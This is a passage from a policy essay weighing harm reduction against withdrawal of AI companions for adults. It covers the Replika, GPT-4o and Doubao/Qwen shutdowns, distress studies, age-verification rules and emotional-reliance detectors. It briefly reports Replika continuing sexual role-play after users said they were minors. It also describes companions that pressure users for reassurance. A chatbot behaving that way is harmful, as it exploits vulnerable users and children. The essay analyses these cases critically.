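Supporters of harm reduction argue on practical grounds that some people will continue a risky activity whatever anyone tells them, and that a service that insists on abstinence loses contact with them. They also argue on moral grounds that these people deserve help while they continue. Neither claim implies that the activity is good for them or that nobody should quit.

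*Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo, Barrio and colleagues, 2017) pooled studies of more than 120,000 patients. About 11 in every 1,000 patients died per year while on methadone, compared with about 36 in every 1,000 after leaving treatment, and the weeks just after leaving were especially dangerous. Patients were not randomly assigned to stay or leave, and those who left may already have been relapsing. But the gap is large, and it is a reason to be careful about taking away an imperfect substitute.

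Supporters of abstinence reply that methadone replaces one dependence with another. Supporters of prohibition add that giving out free needles leads people to think society accepts injecting. The United States barred federal funding for needle exchanges for most of the years between 1988 and 2015. A 2004 World Health Organization review found no convincing evidence that exchanges increased drug use. The worry is more serious with a pleasant new product, because people who never had the original problem might take it up.

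Vapes are such products, and England and Australia treated them differently. English health officials estimated in 2015 that vaping was about 95% less harmful than smoking, and in 2023 the government promised free starter kits to a million smokers. Australia required a prescription for nicotine vapes from October 2021. Since July 2024 it has allowed only pharmacies to sell vapes, though adults in most states can now buy weaker ones without a prescription.

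Vapes help smokers quit. *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (Hajek et al., 2019) assigned 886 smokers to vapes or to products such as patches and gum. After a year, 18% of the vape group had stopped smoking, compared with 10% of the others. However, 80% of those who had quit with vapes were still vaping. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the goal is to reduce harm or to end nicotine use.

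The national figures do not show which approach serves adults better. Smoking fell in the United Kingdom from 14.1% of adults in 2019 to 11.9% in 2023, and daily smoking fell in Australia from 11.0% to 8.3% over roughly the same period, though Australia also taxes tobacco very heavily. Australia's prescription rule did not stop vaping, which rose from 2.5% to 7.0%, and most vapers there bought their vapes illegally. In England, many young people who had never smoked began to vape.

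The case for harm reduction is harder to make for AI companions than for vapes, because officials can compare a vape with a cigarette, but nobody knows how harmful the widower's evenings with his AI companion are or what he would do without them. Companies have withdrawn companions from adults several times, though, and those cases give some evidence of what happens afterward.

### Replika, February 2023

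On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Luka had 20 days to comply. It tightened its age checks and also removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide, without notice. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March Luka restored erotic role-play for existing users.

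The regulator had reason to act. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), which examines complaints about Replika, cites reports that the chatbot often continued sexual role-play after users had said they were minors. Those reports were a reason to keep minors out and make the chatbot stop when asked, but not to take the feature from adults who wanted it.

De Freitas and colleagues studied the reaction in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, using 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day. Posting rose sharply overall, but the negative share also grew, from about a quarter to well over a third, and stayed high for nearly a month. The researchers found no such change in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update.

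They also counted posts with phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone". These rose from 4 posts (0.13%) in the month before the change to 63 (0.65%) afterwards. Forum moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines.

*Technically Love* (2026) examines Reddit discussions of several platforms and finds that people who complained about tighter restrictions often asked for or recommended other apps, usually ones with looser rules on erotic content. Users who switched for that reason may have ended up with less protection than before.

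### GPT-4o, August 2025 and February 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5, and gave users no time to prepare. After protests, it restored the model for paying users within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts show what the protesters wanted, but not how many people were distressed, since one person can post hundreds of times. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which would still be hundreds of thousands of people. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had made another model the default and offered GPT-4o only to subscribers.

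The protest was about practical losses as well as grief. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts and finds that 13% mentioned reliance on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks. One user called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". De Freitas later compared the two episodes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Both caused a backlash, but Replika's users expressed more sadness, used more language that suggested poor mental health, and more often wrote that their companion was gone altogether.

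Many users who missed GPT-4o called its successors cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and rejected it. The users may still have been right that they lost something, because a new model can score as well on empathy and not sound like the one they knew.

In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, people with AI companions described writing instructions to restore the old behaviour, or moving the companion to another company's chatbot. They found platform changes more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. People with some technical skill could also reach an older version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer service.

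### Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, summer 2026

Three large Chinese assistants dropped customised characters around the time China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao in June. ByteDance gave Doubao's users twelve days' notice that theirs would end on 15 July, and Alibaba gave Qwen's users six days' notice that theirs would end on 10 July, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026).

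Qwen's users lost their characters' settings and their past conversations. Doubao's users could view and export theirs until ByteDance deleted them on 15 October (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*). ByteDance also invited Doubao's users to move their characters to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. It evidently believed it could still offer companions under the new rules, so the law probably did not require it to end these relationships. The withdrawal also affected people who had no emotional attachment to their characters, since users had built some for learning languages and writing scenes (China Economic Review, 2026, *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots*).

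The evidence on distress in China comes from public posts and interviews. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate who had talked to a video game character for more than five hours a day. She credited it with pulling her out of self-doubt and said ByteDance had "effectively ended our relationship". Another user, Chen, had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a copy of her ex-boyfriend. After the shutdown, she moved the copy to Maoxiang and paid for another version elsewhere, but neither felt the same.

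Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* that some users suspect the government wants to raise the birth rate. The "millions" in that title are hard to check. Doubao had more than 8 million characters in May 2024, but some people had made several, and no public figure shows how many people considered a character their partner.

### How widespread was the distress?

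*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study, lists 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company changed or ended an AI companion. In 20 of them users got no adequate explanation beforehand, and in 22 they got no practical help such as an export tool. Nineteen cases had enough Reddit data to analyse, about seven million posts and comments in total. The researchers used software to classify each post and comment, then compared the two weeks after a change with the 90 days before it, using three unrelated forums to account for wider trends.

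After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. The last figure is uncertain because its 95% interval includes no change. Some changes were more severe and took away a way of relating to the companion, such as a favourite model or romantic role-play. After these changes, the odds of suicidal expression, relative to the earlier trend, were 46% higher than after milder ones. Anxiety, depression and stress then faded faster after the severe changes than after the milder ones, though two weeks is too short to show whether everyone recovered.

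This is stronger evidence of distress than a collection of moving posts, but it measures the mood of forums rather than of individual users. If upset users post more after a shutdown and contented ones say nothing, the forum becomes gloomier even though most users feel the same as before. Do and colleagues also included most of the milder changes only if users had visibly objected, so the sample leaves out changes that nobody minded.

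These figures may also understate users' distress. Many people think it is silly to mourn a chatbot, and *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) warns that users who expect to be judged may play down their distress. Jaime Banks, who studies such losses, told Syracuse iSchool that people may be going through deep grief without support. The widower, who has never posted on Reddit, would not appear in any of these figures.

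It is fair to conclude that sudden withdrawals have seriously distressed some adults, but their share of all users is unknown. A company could estimate it by surveying a random sample of its users before and after a change.

### What harm reduction would look like

Harm reduction first requires the assistant to stay in the conversation. A needle exchange can offer a blood test because people keep coming back, and an assistant can help someone in a crisis only while they are still talking to it. If the widower says at midnight that he cannot bear the house without his wife, the assistant should answer him rather than change the subject. If he says that he wants to die, it should keep talking with him about it while helping him reach a person.

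The widower's assistant can be warm without claiming to need him. It could simply wish him goodnight, and he would lose nothing he values. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described a companion that constantly asked for reassurance that its user loved it. De Freitas distinguishes between wanting comfort from a companion and feeling responsible for comforting it. He would keep the features that give comfort, such as constant availability and empathy, and remove displays of distress when the user leaves. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could tell users that it doesn't suffer while they are offline.

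When a company has to change a companion, it could meet Lange's demand for notice and an opt-out period by running the old and new versions side by side for some months and letting each user choose when to switch. Changing the companion gradually without announcing it would be much worse, because a man whose companion responded slightly less warmly every week might think he was the one who had changed.

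Limited evidence suggests that advance notice helps. In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 26 people talk to a companion that then disappeared, with or without a warning. Those who were warned felt less loss, and the people who had become most attached benefited most. In the Reddit data, poor communication made no clear difference on the day of a change, but it was followed by a larger increase in depressive language over the next few days.

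Letting users go back to an earlier version also helps. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine that an update had made theirs cold. Their expected mourning averaged 51 on a 100-point scale, or 39 if they could restore the old version. Those who imagined no change averaged 8. The loss was imagined, but the results suggest that being able to restore the old version reduces grief somewhat and that avoiding the change reduces it far more.

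Users should also be able to export their conversations. Loneliness rose more sharply after changes when companies offered no practical help, but few companies offered any and the help took several forms, so the benefit cannot be credited to exports alone. A saved history will not bring the companion back, as Chen found, but it would preserve the widower's two years of stories about his wife.

The assistant can support human contact without lecturing. When he mentions his sister, it can ask how she is or help him write to her. It could also leave some things for other people to do. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely and saw more people, and the difference in loneliness was still there two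 weeks after they went back to AI. Some had asked other people for help they would normally have got from a chatbot.

This is the best evidence for abstinence, but the participants had agreed to a short break, and 84% mainly used AI for productivity. The trial does not show that someone who loses a confidant against his will becomes less lonely. It better supports offering the widower a voluntary break, or suggesting that he ask a neighbour about the boiler, than ending his conversations about his wife.

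### Objections and replies

Harm reduction may draw in new users, because a well-behaved companion with a safety policy looks respectable to people who would otherwise never have tried one. England's experience with young vapers shows that this risk is real. Critics can object that harm reduction therefore normalises a harmful product, but the evidence does not establish that companions harm the typical adult. A company can also reduce the risk directly by restricting advertising and waiting for the user to ask for intimacy, so that people who use an assistant for other tasks do not end up with a companion unintentionally.

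Another objection is that no safe level of use is known. Talayeh Aledavood, who worked on the Finnish-led study of Replika users, told Aalto University, "we don’t yet know what these systems are doing to us." But no dangerous level is known either, so this uncertainty cannot justify a particular cut-off. Needle exchanges opened without an established safe dose of heroin, because clean needles were better than dirty ones at any dose. Similarly, a companion that lets people leave is better than one that pressures them to stay, however long they talk.

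Still, given the uncertainty, companies cannot honestly tell users that a well-designed companion is safe. The uncertainty is also a better reason to be cautious about new products than to withdraw existing ones, because people who have not started using a companion have none to lose.

The hardest objection to answer is that the provider profits from continued use. A needle exchange does not earn more when people inject more often, but a company that sells AI companions could use the language of harm reduction to defend any practice that keeps customers talking. Tobacco companies that sell vapes face the same suspicion. One remedy, proposed in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, is to keep measures of engagement out of emotional conversations. A flat subscription also gives the company less reason to prolong each conversation, though the company still wants customers to renew.

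Harm reduction by a seller needs independent checks, because neither harm reduction nor withdrawal works if outsiders have to take the company's word for it. Withdrawal can also be self-interested. Of the 30 cases that Do and colleagues collected, 11 had commercial or organisational causes, such as a company running out of money.

Supporters of harm reduction should also accept that some products are too dangerous to keep supplying while the company repairs them. If a model encourages delusions or suicide, the company should withdraw or replace it quickly, even if many users love it. In most such cases, the company can still give users notice, let them export their data, and offer a decent substitute.

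### What does grief show?

A supporter of abstinence might say that grief over losing a chatbot proves the harm, just as shaking and sweating show that a drinker has become dependent on alcohol. On this view, a person who is devastated by the loss should never have become so attached.

But people also grieve for things that were good for them. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various losses on a 100-point scale. They gave Replika an average of 64, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Grief for a pet is not evidence that the pet was bad for its owner. The users came from Replika's online communities, so they were probably more attached than most, but even strong attachment is not in itself harmful.

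Psychologists do not agree on what to call the bond. De Freitas argues that users show all the established signs of attachment, including distress at separation. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports that a review of 12 studies concludes the research falls short of showing either true attachment or a behavioural addiction. Whichever view is right, evidence that a product is harmful has to come from how someone was living while using it. Sixth Tone reports that Chen's chats had become an addiction that made her cling to the past. That would have been a reason for concern even if Doubao had never shut down her companion, and the shutdown did not cure the addiction, since she went looking for a replacement.

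The claim that withdrawal itself does harm is better supported. Distress rose when companies made the changes, and in Replika's case it had not risen in the same weeks a year earlier. The original product may still be partly to blame. Lange's argument about providers' power implies that a company exposes people to this loss when it encourages them to confide in a companion it can delete at any time.

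Grief may also not indicate either kind of harm. It can be a normal response to losing something valued, and it often fades. A user who mourned for two weeks and then began to see more of her friends might be glad that the company had acted, but a user who moved the next day to an app with fewer safeguards gained nothing.

Researchers could tell these outcomes apart by following people for a year after a withdrawal and comparing them with similar people who kept their companions. The studies of Replika and the other disruptions covered only weeks. Their findings support giving notice, choice and practical help to users who are already attached, but provide no evidence that taking a companion away leads its user back to other people.

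## Why should the rules change at 18, and what does checking age cost adults?

A 15-year-old who wants to spend her evenings with an AI boyfriend has a much weaker claim to be left alone than the widower. Even Mill would agree, since he applied his harm principle only to adults. But to treat the two differently, a company has to check his age as well as hers.

### Why childhood is different

One reason for treating minors differently is that their judgement is still developing. Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. The ability to reason in calm conditions reached adult levels at about 16, but self-restraint and related traits kept maturing past 18. Users need self-restraint more than calm reasoning when they are talking at midnight to an AI companion that claims to love them. The study supports caution with teenagers but does not single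 out 18, because reasoning ability alone would suggest a lower age and self-restraint a higher one.

Parents also have an authority over their children that nobody has over the widower. They know the child, are responsible for her upbringing, and may make decisions for her that would be insulting if a company made them for a grown man. This is a stronger argument for parental controls than for a flat ban, because a ban also overrides parents who would have said yes.

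The third argument appeals to the child's own later freedom. In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), Feinberg argued that children have some rights that others must hold in trust until the children can use them. An adult can violate such a right years in advance by closing off options the child would have had. If a girl practised intimacy only with software between the ages of 12 and 17, she might reach adulthood without skills she would then want. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a delay needs little evidence to justify it, because she can take up an AI boyfriend at 18 and will have lost little by waiting. The widower has already formed his values, and he may not have decades to make up for a delay.

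One objection to a fixed age limit is that capacity varies within every age group. Some 16-year-olds understand chatbots and themselves better than some 50-year-olds do. The law occasionally allows for this, as in *Gillick* (1985), when Britain's highest court held that a girl under 16 could consent to medical treatment if she understood it well enough. But a doctor can judge a girl's understanding by talking to her, whereas a chatbot company would have to test the maturity of millions of strangers, and it would have a commercial interest in the results.

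An age limit is a cruder test but a less intrusive one, and nobody can fail it for being unusual. It is also fairer than it looks, because everyone spends the same number of years under it, whereas a limit based on a psychiatric diagnosis could last for life. Because an age limit is crude, it can justify only restrictions that a mature 17-year-old could reasonably be asked to accept for a year. The objection does not support restricting adults. If some adults have poor judgement, the remedy is to look for evidence that a particular choice is not voluntary, as soft paternalism requires.

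### Adulthood already comes in steps

Some legal protections based on age continue after 18. In Great Britain, the maximum stake on a single spin of an online slot game has been £5 since April 2025, and £2 for people aged 18 to 24 since May 2025. The government argued that young adults had higher rates of problem gambling, less money to lose and brains that were still developing. They may still gamble for as long as they like.

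Generational tobacco bans, unlike age limits, never expire for the people they cover. New Zealand passed a law in 2022 against ever selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, then repealed it before the ban took effect. In 2024 the British government introduced a bill with the same cut-off date, and in November 2025 the Maldives began enforcing a ban for people born from 2007 onwards. Under such a ban, a shop could eventually sell cigarettes to a man of 50 but have to refuse his brother of 49. The ban is meant to end smoking without taking cigarettes from people who already smoke, but it subjects the younger brother to hard paternalism for life, however good his judgement is.

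The one advantage of a generational ban on AI companions is that it would not take them away from people who are already attached. But it would need evidence of harm on the scale of tobacco's, which does not exist for companions. The slot limit is a more serious model. A middle tier for people aged 18 to 24 might keep break reminders on and let a companion flirt only after the user asked it to.

The case for such a tier is that self-restraint is still maturing at these ages, and that young adults turn to chatbots for emotional support far more often than people the widower's age. The case against it is that a 19-year-old can marry, vote and join the army, so it would be strange to stop her from choosing her own chatbot. The British government could also point to gambling surveys that showed a higher risk among the young, whereas the chatbot trials described earlier do not establish that a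 22-year-old comes to more harm than a 40-year-old from the same conversations.

A separate tier for young adults would also require chatbot companies to start collecting documents from most of their young users, to tell 24-year-olds from 25-year-olds. British gambling sites can add a second age line at almost no cost because they already have to verify every customer's identity and date of birth before taking a bet. For chatbots, the tier would be worth having only as a set of defaults that any young adult could switch off. A company could then rely on the age the user gives, because someone who lied would gain only what they could have had by changing a setting. A person turning 18 could keep the protections from the teenage version until they chose to drop them.

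### What the new rules require

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. OpenAI says the model in this version should avoid romantic replies, avoid fostering emotional dependence and never suggest that it is conscious or can feel. It treats self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content more cautiously, reminds teenagers to take breaks and keeps identifying itself as AI. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

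The rules for adults differ most on romance, where the 2025 Model Spec limits what the model initiates rather than what the user requests.

New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026, makes similar restrictions law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, an earlier version, puts them under the heading "Prohibition on unsafe chatbot features for minors". Before Hochul signed the bill, the law firm Fox Rothschild listed what it would bar a companion from doing with users under 18: suggesting that it is human, stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, presenting its output as personal opinion or emotional appeal, and flattering the user.

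The effect on adults depends largely on how a company must identify minors. BillTrack50, a service that summarises legislation, described an earlier version of the bill as covering only users whom the operator actually knew to be under 18, with the attorney general to make rules on determining age. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes the version that passed as requiring age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age. Age assurance requires a company to assess every user, whereas an actual-knowledge rule lets it leave everyone alone until it learns that someone is a child.

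The Business Council of New York State objected for a different reason, warning that the bill "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. A business lobby has reason to exaggerate, but some companies do prefer to exclude minors altogether. Character.AI, for example, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. If such a company mistakes an adult for a child, the adult loses the companion instead of getting a more restricted one.

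The European Union's plans could affect adults more. The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states can still change it. The draft has more than 40 articles, and Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that they include duties for chatbots and fairly specific rules on establishing users' ages. The news coverage was mostly about social media, and the Commission's official summary, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, puts most weight on stopping children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves.

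Article 14 covers both AI companions and general chatbots that minors can reach. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that companies would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations unless safety required it. Companies would also have to assess the risks before release, and all but small companies would have to keep monitoring them afterwards.

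Roeingh sees a difficulty with both duties. Harm from a companion may build up over months of individually harmless messages, so a company can hardly test for it before release. Memory can strengthen attachment, but it also lets a chatbot connect tonight's conversation with what a child said about suicide yesterday, which is why there is an exception for safety.

Galissaire (2026) writes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the duties would apply unless the company had established through age assurance that the user was over 18. An adult of unknown age would therefore be treated as a child. If the widower lived in Lyon and the draft became law unchanged, his assistant could not keep his wife's name from one evening to the next until the company had established that he was an adult. In some cases an estimate of his age might be enough, and he would not have to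 do anything. But LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue, so few companies would treat a user as an adult if they were unsure of his age.

Australia's Parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care law in November 2026. The law's clause on emotionally intimate chatbots concerns children, although some headlines implied a ban for everyone. An Australian adult may still have an AI girlfriend. As in New York, the law affects adults mainly through the need to work out who is a child. Australian industry codes had already begun in March 2026 to require companion chatbots that can produce sexual material to check that users are old enough for it.

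### How ChatGPT guesses a user's age

OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT users in January 2026. Its model uses how long an account has existed, the times of day it is active, how the person uses it over time and the age they gave. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* lists three reasons for giving a user the teenage version: age information in the account, a verified age, or a prediction that the user is under 18. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems can make mistakes.

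When the system is unsure of a user's age, OpenAI defaults to the under-18 experience. Altman announced this in September 2025 and accepted that adults might have to show identification in some cases or countries, which he called a privacy compromise worth making. This is a reasonable choice for OpenAI, since a wrongly restricted adult can complain, while a child who slips through may come to harm. But the company has chosen to misclassify more adults in order to misclassify fewer children.

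An adult who is placed in the teenage version of ChatGPT can verify their age and ask ChatGPT to remove the protections, as MacRumors explains in *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). An outside company, Persona, runs the check and asks for a live selfie or a government identity document. OpenAI says it receives the result but not the images. So the appeal is quick for most people, but adults bear the burden of proof and must give Persona a selfie or an identity document to meet it.

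### What does the 12% figure measure?

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's age prediction system had at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, it would treat 120,000 of every million minors as adults. This is the best-known figure about the system, but it describes only one stage of development, and OpenAI may have improved on it since.

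The 12% figure measures only how often the system misses minors. There appears to be no public figure for how often ChatGPT mistakes adults for children. A system that misses 12% of minors could wrongly flag almost no adults, or a fifth of them.

The table shows how different rates of the second error would affect a million adult users. The rates are illustrative, and the last column assumes that one in five wrongly flagged adults cannot or will not prove their age.

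| Adults wrongly taken for minors | Placed in the teenage version | Still there after appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 12% | 120,000 | 24,000 |

Most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users are presumably adults, so an error of even 1% would affect several million people.

Reducing one error also increases the other. Suppose a service has a million adults and 100,000 minors, and its system misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It places 88,000 minors and 50,000 adults in the teenage version, so more than a third of that version's users are adults. If the company makes the system stricter, so that it misses only 6% of minors but flags 10% of adults, it protects 6,000 more minors and restricts 50,000 more adults, or about eight adults for each extra minor. That may still be worth it if the restriction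 is mild and adults can lift it easily. It would be much harder to justify if they lost an AI companion they had used for two years.

Young adults will make up most of the adults mistaken for children. A 60-year-old with an old account who often discusses his pension is unlikely to be mistaken for a child, but a 19-year-old student with a new account and questions about coursework might well be. Estimating age from photographs is also unreliable for people close to 18. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from faces. The best was wrong by about three years on average on one large set of photographs, and most programs made larger errors with women's faces. In effect, young adults already have a middle tier that applies rules designed for children, without any public decision to create it.

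### What adults pay

An age check is meant to protect children, so it is not paternalistic towards the widower. The harm principle allows some burden on adults for that purpose, but whoever requires the check must show that the burden is proportionate and that no gentler method would work.

The most direct drawback for adults is that they may be mistaken for minors and given the teenage version. For a man who uses ChatGPT for recipes, this may be a small nuisance. It matters more to a novelist writing about a suicide, an example Altman gave of work that the adult version should help with and the teenage version should not. Someone in a relationship with the assistant would find that it could suddenly no longer use loving words. The distress people felt when Replika's role-play and GPT-4o were withdrawn suggests that this could hurt, and being taken for a child would add humiliation.

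American courts have long resisted limiting adults to what is suitable for children. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a law against selling books that might corrupt the young, because it left adults with "only what is fit for children". But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages, and treated the burden on adults as incidental. That ruling concerned sexual material that a state may keep from minors, so a state probably could not rely on it to require adults to show identification before receiving ordinary affection from a chatbot.

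Critics of age checks raise privacy most often. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Schmon (2026) argues in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the proposal would expand intrusive age verification and undermine all users' privacy. LaCasse quotes the head of the European Consumer Organisation, who wants better protection for children but says that age verification is "not a silver bullet". LaCasse also quotes an industry lobbyist, who warns that so much identity data would attract criminals. The lobbyist's members would have to pay for the checks, but the warning has some support. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age.

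A leaked passport is more dangerous when it is linked to two years of conversations about a dead wife, or to a secret AI boyfriend, because the link could be used for blackmail. The danger depends heavily on the design. A leak at the chatbot company exposes no identity document if an independent service confirms only that someone is over 18, without learning which site requested the check or telling the site who the person is. The European Commission has promised an age verification tool meant to preserve privacy in this way, expected by the end of 2026.

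Predicting age from behaviour spares most people from showing documents. But the company has to analyse how everybody uses the service, adults included, and users may never learn which habit made them look young. It would help if OpenAI told flagged users the main reason and let them dispute it without a camera. An old account, or a payment card that only adults can hold, could serve as evidence of age.

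Some adults can't easily prove their age. Researchers at the University of Maryland estimated in 2024 that about seven million adult American citizens had no current government photo ID. According to Euronews' *The EU wants to protect children online. What about everyone else?* (2026), critics of the KIDS Act fear that age-based protection could further exclude disabled people, migrants and people without papers. A selfie works well as proof of age for a man of 60, but less well for an undocumented woman of 20 who looks 17 and may have few other people to confide in. Any fair system needs another way for her to prove her age, such as having a doctor or charity vouch for it.

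Other adults have documents but will refuse to show them. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) examined internet searches in American states that had begun to require age checks for pornography. Searches for the largest site that complied by withdrawing fell by about half, while searches for a large site that did not comply rose by about half. The search data do not measure visits or show how many of the people were adults. But if users of companion apps behave similarly, strict checks will push some adults, and some of the children the law was meant to protect, towards companies with the weakest safeguards. Australia's online safety regulator has likewise found that teenagers get round the country's social media age limit fairly easily.

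### Do age checks buy adults more freedom?

Supporters of age checks reasonably reply that a company unable to tell adults from children has to choose one set of rules for both, and that fear of harming a child will push it towards the stricter set. Once it can tell them apart, it can let adults do as they like. Altman's promise of erotica for verified adults rested on this argument.

The argument is sound, but adults have so far gained little in practice. OpenAI began predicting ages in January 2026 and launched the teenage version in August, but the adult mode that was supposed to accompany the checks remains shelved. A man who proves to OpenAI that he is 60 escapes the rules for teenagers, which returns him to the product he had before the age checks. He does not get erotica, a way to decline being switched to another model when he seems distressed, or an exemption from the rule on real-world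 ties.

The same would be true under the KIDS Act. An adult who passed the age check could keep using a chatbot's memory, which every adult in Europe can now use without a check.

This test may be a little unfair, because it cannot show what would have happened without age checks. After the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and the political pressure that followed, OpenAI might have banned romantic language for everyone. If the checks prevented that, adults have gained something. The gain is plausible for romance, where the rules for adults and minors now differ sharply, but much less plausible for erotica, where verified adults and children are both still refused.

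Some of OpenAI's reasons for shelving adult mode concerned adults rather than children. This weakens the bargain in which adults prove their age in return for fewer restrictions. An age check can remove only the restrictions that exist because a user might be a child. If a company also doubts that adults can handle intimacy with a machine, proof of age won't lift the restrictions based on that doubt, and the company should say so before asking for identification.

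## Where could proportionate lines be drawn?

A company that checks the widower's age can learn that he is an adult, but not whether he is one of the few adults whose attachment to a chatbot is harming them. A rule aimed at those few can work only if the company can tell them apart from other adults who use chatbots.

### Can a company recognise emotional reliance?

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for signs of emotional reliance in 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika. Five researchers marked the users' messages for 14 behaviours, such as seeking comfort from the AI, letting it settle emotional questions or claiming that nobody else could meet the user's needs. They separately marked harms connected with the AI, such as distress. About 63% of the conversations contained at least one of these behaviours, but only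 10.5% contained a visible harm.

The list of behaviours is broad enough to include confiding in the AI about one's private life and treating it as a real companion. The widower does both every evening, and Nguyen and colleagues consider neither harmful in itself. Some of the harms are also hard to blame on attachment. One man told his AI companion that his wife had been unfaithful and was furious when it asked for his name. A woman felt worse after her chatbot urged her to see a therapist, because she could not afford one. If a company took her distress as a sign of reliance and pointed her to other people more often, it would repeat what had upset her.

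The team then tested whether three open-weight language models could find the same behaviours. At least one set-up worked satisfactorily for 12 of the 14. No set-up detected users saying that they no longer needed to talk to other people, or users returning compulsively. These two behaviours are among the closest to what emotional reliance means, but the researchers had only six examples of them to test. The test was also much easier than real use, because one in five messages showed the behaviour. If a detector caught 80% of the cases in such a test, and 80% of its flags were right, only about 2% of the same detector's flags would be right where 0.15% of messages showed the behaviour.

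Grading the severity of attachment doesn't remove the difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to screen 1.5 million Claude conversations and rate the relevant ones on seven scales, including attachment and dependency. On a test set of 50 conversations, the ratings exactly matched a human labeller's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. But a difference of one level can matter a great deal, because one level separates mild attachment, a pleasant routine that leaves the person's self-worth intact, from moderate attachment, in which the AI is taking the place of human relationships.

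One conversation may contain too little information. Nguyen and colleagues recommend looking for patterns over time, although at least half of their participants with usable dates donated histories covering no more than a few hours. In *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, Picano and Niyato (2026) propose choosing each reply for its likely effect on the relationship. Their system estimates which of five stages a user has reached, from practical use to the displacement of human relationships. It updates the estimate after every message and rules out replies that leave no sufficiently safe way to continue.

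In Picano and Niyato's simulations, the system estimated the stage wrongly on about 44% of turns when it used the history, and on about 65% when it used only the latest message. No company should restrict anyone based on an estimate that is wrong nearly half the time. A policy of always choosing the safest reply, which meant steering users towards other people, prevented every simulated harm but scored only about 0.25 out of 1 for usefulness. Picano and Niyato had assumed that such replies protect people, so the result is not evidence that they do.

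OpenAI already tracks some risks across conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short factual notes that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time when earlier chats are relevant to a serious danger. On difficult test cases spread over several conversations, the changes improved the rate of safe replies about suicide and self-harm by 39%. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance.

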